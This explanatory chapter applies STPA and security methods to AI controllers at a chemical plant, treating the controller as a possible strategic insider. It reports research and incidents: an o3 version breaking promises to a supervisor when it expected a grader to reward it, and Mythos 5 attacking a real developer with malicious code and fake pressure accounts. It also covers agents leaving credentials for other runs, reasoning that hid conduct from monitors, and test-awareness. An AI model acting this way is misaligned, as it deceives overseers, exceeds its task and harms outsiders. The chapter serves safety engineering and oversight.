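### STPA for losing control of AI

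Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, looked for general ways people could lose control of an AI system. They analysed a simple control loop in which a person, such as an employee of an AI service provider, sends commands to a process that contains the AI and gets feedback from it. They took the system to be in operation and considered each part of the loop in turn.

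Barrett and colleagues produced a table of causes that analysts can use as prompts. Each entry links a hazard and a command to a scenario and the characteristics of AI behind it. For example, an AI system may process information much faster than the person supervising it, or a company may set safety limits too loosely because it depends so heavily on the system. Engineers can start from a hazard and look for causes, while people who write rules for AI can start from a characteristic and see which hazards it leads to. They demonstrated the table on an intelligence agency's use of AI agents to monitor chats.

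They chose STPA partly because it already covers people, who, like AI, can be hard to understand and can deceive their supervisors. They point out that a chief executive can control an organisation that knows far more than any one person. They concede that AI may differ from people in its speed and in how widely it can deceive. The analogy supports putting AI in a control diagram, but it does not show that controls that work on employees will work on AI.

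Barrett and colleagues did not compare their table with other methods and did not claim that it is the best approach. They left out groups of AI agents, AI systems that act as the controller or advise a human controller, and people who deliberately undermine control. They also left open whether the framework would work for AI more capable than humans.

Two of these exclusions matter a great deal for a plant. If AI regulates the reactor's feed, the table helps with the loop in which an operator supervises the AI, but not with the loop in which the AI controls the valve. And without malicious people, the analysis covers only part of what STPA-Sec covers. Analysts would have to add the missing causes themselves. For the feed controller, they might begin with these invented scenarios:

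| Part of the system | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | The records contain no cooling failures | Someone adds false records in which more feed lowers the pressure |
| Readings during use | A new sensor reports pressure in different units | An intruder sends readings chosen to make the network open the valve |
| Stored model | A technician installs last year's version | An intruder replaces the model |
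| Operator's supervision | The controller changes the feed faster than the operator can follow | An intruder hides the changes from the operator's screen |

The pressure switch with its own feed valve would protect the reactor in all eight cases if it worked, and the engineers can assess it without deciding which class the AI controller belongs to.

### Language models as designers and analysts

Using AI as a design tool is easier to justify when people can check what it produces. If a language model writes a 50-line program for the blade's interlock, an engineer can read every line and test the program against the one-second limit. IEC's draft definitions for the third edition call this "direct verification", meaning that checking the tool's output does not rely on any other software tool. Although TR 5469 gives no adequate method for a class III model even at level B, the safety case can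 rest on the engineers' verification instead of on the model if they verify all of the code, which would be much harder with 50,000 lines.

A hazard analysis is harder to check, because the worst mistake is usually an omission. Mylius argues that a structured method such as STPA makes language models more practical to use, since it divides the work into small tasks and records how the results depend on each other. A reviewer can then see which commands the model covered and which hazard it linked to each. Mylius expects models that spend more time reasoning to become more reliable at this work, but gives no error rates. Graydon and Lehman, whom Mylius cites, examined the use of language models to write safety arguments and concluded that people should treat such uses as experimental until research validates them.

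A useful test would measure what the model adds to a human team. Suppose the team misses 20 of 100 known scenarios and the model misses 30. If their misses are independent, only about six scenarios would be missed by both. But if the model learned from the same published examples as the team, it might miss all 20 that the team missed and add nothing. The test should also count false suggestions, since a team that must reject 200 of them may stop reading carefully before it reaches a real one.

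Until a company has such results for its own kind of equipment, its analysts should finish their own list before asking a language model for additions. This keeps them from copying the model's omissions, and the model can still suggest something they overlooked. They should also avoid sending a finished hazard analysis to an outside service less well protected than the plant's own files.

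## Checking whether the methods hold for a system that may act strategically

If an AI controller opens the reactor's feed valve too far because its training data contained no cooling failures, engineers can treat it as an unreliable part. They estimate how often it makes errors and add a safeguard against them. This works if the controller makes the same errors whether or not anyone is watching.

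### What counts as strategic behaviour

A strategic system chooses its behaviour partly by predicting how its overseers will respond. These overseers may be operators, test engineers, or software that scores or monitors the system's output.

To test whether a system is acting strategically, an engineer would keep the process the same, change only the system's information about its overseers, and see whether its behaviour changes. The AI controller is acting strategically if it holds the reactor at 8 bar when its inputs suggest that an inspector is reading the log, but lets the pressure rise to 9.5 bar for extra output when they suggest that nobody is. A controller that runs at 9.5 bar in both cases is faulty but not strategic. The same is true of one that works well on a test bench but badly in the plant because the plant's sensors are noisier, since its behaviour doesn't depend on a prediction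 about people.

The same dangerous command can have four kinds of cause:

| Kind of cause | Why the feed valve opens too far | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault | The controller learned from records with no cooling failures | Better training data |
| Outside attack | An intruder sends "open" commands straight to the valve | Protect the connection |
| Hijacked AI | An intruder feeds the controller inputs that make it open the valve | Keep the intruder away from the inputs |
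| Strategic behaviour | Training favoured high output, and the controller predicts that nobody will object in time | No general remedy known, so limit what the controller can do |

Strategic behaviour is also different from cheating. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-hacking, where a model gets a high score through actions its designers did not intend, from reward-seeking, where it reasons about what would score highly and acts on that. A game-playing program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is reward-hacking, even if it has no concept of a score. A model that could rig its tests, but doesn't because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking but still behaves as intended, so a strategic system can have a perfect record.

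People can lose control of a system that isn't strategic. Barrett and colleagues cite a distinction between active loss of control, where an AI system undermines human control, and passive loss, where people stop supervising it properly. Passive loss can happen when an operator trusts the controller so much that nobody looks at the screen.

### An experiment that changes only the belief

In July 2026, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, published an experiment close to the test just described. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a language model follows its developers or its grader after reinforcement learning. The grader is an automated system that scores the model's outputs, and training strengthens whatever scored well. If the grader rewards what the developers want,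 the two kinds of model look exactly alike.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains how they told the two apart. They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. For a behaviour *f*, they then calculated

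gap = R(grader wants *f*, leadership doesn't) − R(leadership wants *f*, grader doesn't),

where R is the share of outputs that show *f*. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. They used training documents because a model that reads about a grader's preferences in its instructions may recognise a test.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from several stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and breaking it to finish the work. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 attempts per condition.

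| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise at about the higher rate even before it saw any of the documents. It mostly kept its promise only when it had information that honesty would score well. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern when the model had a reason to falsify a report. They also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the model increasingly sided with the grader, while its choices between other authorities changed much less.

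In these tasks, the late version meets the definition of a strategic system because the two copies differed only in what they had learned about the grader and the leadership. The 9% should concern an assessor most, since a version that expects honesty to score well would look honest in an honesty test.

The experiment does not show that the model had a long-term plan. The method cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal, although only the second would have a reason to stop cooperating once nobody could correct it. The results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and they do not describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

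The effect may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reported that it did not replicate on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work, and warned that a negative result on a new model could mean either no reward-seeking or a poor set-up. The Olmo result is still a good reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning makes models strategic.

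### A security test that reached real people

On 28 July 2026, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had been testing models under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters turned off and access to the internet. One of the models was Anthropic's Mythos 5, whose task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

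In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project whose owner had no connection to the test, and created fake accounts to pressure the owner to accept it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that this did no real-world harm.

The institute's researchers then replayed the run to find out what would have stopped it (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They took the summary of earlier work that the model was about to continue from and added up to 16 statements indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They ran each version of the summary 25 times, with a simulator answering the model's commands so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model directly whether an attack would do harm.

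With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 statements, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the model whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file. All the clearly invalid reasons they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would let the task continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training reinforced it because it helps models finish tasks, but they lacked the information about training to confirm this.

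A second experiment tested eight models on 100 simulated security tasks. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Four other models tried in 0.3% to 8% of runs, and the remaining two never did.

This is strong evidence that a capable model can ignore limits on its task, but weaker evidence that it can act strategically. Mythos 5 tried to deceive the maintainer, who was not its overseer. In only 2% of runs, it wrote in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model respects its limits. Most of its attacks therefore don't seem to have depended on a prediction about the testers.

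The newer Anthropic models attacked less but also suspected an alignment test more often, which makes their results harder to interpret. They may be better at respecting limits or at recognising tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. Doing so would take an experiment like the one on o3, which changes the model's belief that it is being tested but keeps the task the same.

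By contrast, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed case of research sabotage by any of the four models examined.

Joint safety and security methods rest on five assumptions that a strategic system could break.

### Is the adversary outside the trusted part?

An AI controller inside the reactor's control zone has valid credentials and a legitimate reason to move the feed valve, so a firewall at the edge of the zone does not restrict how it moves the valve.

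Security engineers already use least privilege, separation of duties and independent checks to guard against malicious insiders. They could put the AI controller in its own zone, allow only a short list of commands to leave that zone, and have a different controller manage the cooling water so that the AI cannot both raise the feed and cut the cooling.

Protection against human insiders also relies on vetting, loyalty to colleagues and fear of prison, none of which has an obvious equivalent for software. Splitting a task between two AI agents may not help much either. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in another of AISI's runs, a Mythos 5 agent published its account credentials for agents in other runs to use, and later left them instructions for coordinating.

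### Does behaviour under test predict behaviour in use?

If a shutdown works in 3,000 realistic tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, because

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The calculation assumes the tests are a fair sample of real demands. If an AI controller can recognise a test, 3,000 successes are evidence only of its behaviour in tests, and another 30,000 would still not show how it responds to real demands.

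Buying devices for nuclear plants anonymously addresses a similar problem with suppliers. The equivalent for an AI controller is a test that looks the same as normal operation, and the safety case would need a separate claim that the controller could not distinguish the two.

That claim may be hard to support. In 89% of runs on the 100 simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that the results of its commands were fabricated. Engineers can make a test more realistic by feeding the controller recorded plant data, but recorded data does not change in response to the controller's commands. They also cannot stage a real runaway reaction to see what the controller does.

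A controller could also mistake real operation for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that models used inside the company showed awareness of being in a simulation 0.76% of the time. If the AI controller treated the real reactor as a simulated one, it might take risks that its designers had ruled out for real plants but not for simulations.

### Is the evidence independent of the system under assessment?

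A safety case that accounts for tampering already has to state who or what could have altered each piece of evidence. If the plant uses an AI controller, the safety case has to include the controller among them. The plant's pressure records should come from a recorder that the controller can't write to, which is ordinary good practice.

The controller's written reasoning is a harder case. Engineers may want to read it to learn why the valve opened, but it comes from the system they are checking. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic concluded that its monitoring software would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a separate incident because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

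A model may never write down some of its reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding from the training of another model, Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of attention to the grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, including episodes where the model wrote nothing about the grader.

A reliable detector of deception would fill much of this gap, but measuring how often a detector misses deception requires examples known to be deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that ambiguity about what a model is doing is a significant barrier to showing that any detector is reliable. For example, researchers with full access to Mythos 5's written reasoning still cannot say for certain whether its statements that the maintainer was simulated were lies, mistakes or something in between.

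### Can a level bound the adversary's capability?

Security levels and attacker grades let a company say which adversaries its protection should withstand. Bloomfield and colleagues also distinguish resilience to the threats a system was designed for from resilience to threats outside the design, and they consider the second much harder to achieve.

Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that an AI model lacked the stealth and situational awareness it would need for scheming. Scheming means pursuing a hidden goal while misleading overseers, and situational awareness is the model's knowledge of its own circumstances.

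*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes gaps that outside reviewers found in the safety case. The case treated a model's lack of either stealth or situational awareness as enough to rule out severe harm. The reviewers wanted it to show that the model lacked both, because a stealthy model without situational awareness could still do severe harm if someone supplied the missing information in its input. They also found the main claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", broader than the evidence, which concerned one setting inside the company.

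*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case for a coding agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5. This safety case, too, includes the argument that the agent lacks the ability to scheme, but that argument is expected to be removed from any future version. The paper also acknowledges that one of its numerical claims, "less than 1 in 40,000", needs more justification.

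An apparent capability limit can also depend on how many tokens (units of text) the tester allows the model to process. When AISI tested an earlier model, Mythos Preview, on simulated attacks, its performance kept improving up to the maximum of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further improvement with more. The model did not complete an exercise based on industrial control equipment because it got stuck on the exercise's ordinary computers, so the result does not show how well it could attack the equipment.

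Limiting what the reactor's controller can physically do, for example with the mechanical stop on the feed valve, is safer than estimating how clever the controller is. A model that advises operators has no such stop, because its influence depends on what it can persuade them to do.

### Does a safe state exist, and can someone force it?

The reactor is in a safe state when the feed valve is closed. A separate shutdown system can close the valve without relying on the AI controller, provided that the shutdown signal does not pass through the controller and the controller cannot change the trip pressure. Engineers would write almost the same requirements to protect the shutdown system from an intruder.

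Some systems have no safe state to fall back to. A car cannot always stop safely on a motorway, and a site that relies on one AI system to share cooling water among several reactors might be in danger if someone switched it off. The company running the site would have to keep a conventional controller running in parallel, or have staff who have practised doing the work by hand.

An AI controller can also cause harm without crossing any limit that a sensor measures. It might run the reactor slightly too hot for years, always below the trip point, and weaken the vessel. Or it might send the company's process recipe to an outsider, a leak that the plant's safety system cannot reverse.

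### One controller, two analyses

An AI controller that raises the reactor's pressure by mistake once a year needs a SIL 3 shutdown, one that fails at most 5 times in 10,000 demands. With the same alarm and relief valve as before, the chance that any one pressure rise ends in a rupture is

0.1 × 0.0005 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁷,

or 1 in 2 million.

Suppose the engineers treat the same controller as a possible insider. Technicians bypass the shutdown for two hours a year to test it. An accidental pressure rise has about a 1 in 4,400 chance of falling in those two hours, which the shutdown's failure figure already includes. An insider could choose those two hours. If the alarm also uses the controller's readings, only the relief valve is left, and the chance of a rupture is 1 in 100, which is 20,000 times as high. A SIL 4 shutdown would make no difference, because it would be bypassed too.

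The plant can fix this at little cost by using a conventional controller whenever the shutdown is bypassed and giving the alarm its own sensor. Each attempt by the AI controller to cause a rupture then has the original 1 in 2 million chance of succeeding, as long as the relief valve can handle the worst combination of feed and cooling that the controller can command.

The number of attempts still matters. The company tolerates one rupture in 2 million years, which allows one pressure rise a year. A faulty part might keep to that average, but an insider could try every day, and the expected rate would rise to

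365 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 0.00018 per year,

or about once in 5,500 years. The engineers therefore need a rule that takes the controller out of service after one unexplained pressure rise, until a person has found the cause.

| Subject | Controller as an unreliable part | Controller as a possible insider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown | Fails at most 5 times in 10,000 demands | The same, and the controller cannot change or bypass it |
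| Alarm | Independent of the controller's likely faults | Own sensor and electronics, beyond the controller's reach |
| Relief valve | Sized for credible faults | Sized for the worst combination of commands |
| Shutdown testing | Bypass time counted in the average | Conventional controller in charge during the bypass |
| Pressure rises | Counted to check the estimate of one a year | The controller leaves service after one that nobody can explain |
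| Test results | Support the estimate of one a year | Support claims about output, but not about intent |
| Records | The controller may keep its own | A separate recorder keeps them |

Most entries in the right-hand column are familiar from protecting the plant against intruders, but the rule about test results is different. It removes the evidence for the estimate of one pressure rise a year, so the company has to enforce that number as a limit instead of predicting it. If the feed valve has a mechanical stop that prevents any dangerous pressure, the company can drop most of the column, but it must still inspect the vessel for slow damage.

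### Can the existing methods absorb the problem?

Engineers who want to keep the existing methods can point to the reactor. STPA-Sec can identify dangerous commands without an analysis of intent, security teams have rules for insiders, and an independent shutdown doesn't depend on the controller being trustworthy. Recent incidents also involved ordinary lapses. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in incidents at several AI companies and AISI was a lack of monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. AISI now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

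The main objection is that engineers have no agreed threat model for a system whose goals they can't determine. A company can guess which doors a burglar will try because it knows the burglar wants money. Barrett and colleagues state that their framework does not attempt to address alignment, or whether an AI system reliably acts as people intend.

Defenders of the existing methods can answer that nobody can read an employee's goals either, which is why STPA-Sec starts from losses. That answer is good when the task is finding hazards but less convincing when it is choosing protections. Companies have long experience of what dishonest employees do, how much they can do alone and what deters them, but very little such experience with AI controllers.

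Another difficulty is that copies of the same AI controller may misbehave together. Suppose a company runs one controller at 50 plants, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving in a given year. If the copies act independently, the chance that all 50 misbehave in the same year is practically zero. If they all respond to the same cue, it is 1 in 1,000. The expected number of misbehaving controllers is 0.05 a year in both cases, and a LOPA sheet for a single reactor would also be the same. But 50 simultaneous emergencies could overwhelm the specialists and fire crews that each plant relies on.

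This is a common-cause failure. Using different makes should help here too, but perhaps less than with valves. Six of the eight models in AISI's 100 tasks attempted the same kind of attack, and they came from two developers. How closely copies agree also seems to depend on the situation. Mythos 5 went outside the test in nine of its 43 original runs, but it continued the attack in all 25 replays that started from the same summary with 16 added statements.

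Plants already take some precautions against harm that has no trip point, such as inspecting vessels for slow damage and restricting access to secret recipes. But engineers set inspection intervals based on the wear they expect, and a strategic controller might cause wear they did not anticipate. Engineers could shorten the intervals and measure the vessel's temperature separately, but this works only for damage someone has thought to measure.

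The existing methods can probably cover an AI system with a narrow job and hard physical limits, such as the feed controller. They are much weaker for a general-purpose agent that writes software, advises operators and plans maintenance across a company, because a mechanical stop can't limit advice. If a company has safely run the AI controller behind an independent shutdown for five years, it has good evidence about the shutdown and the limits around the controller, but it should not use that record to justify letting the same model decide when the shutdown needs testing.
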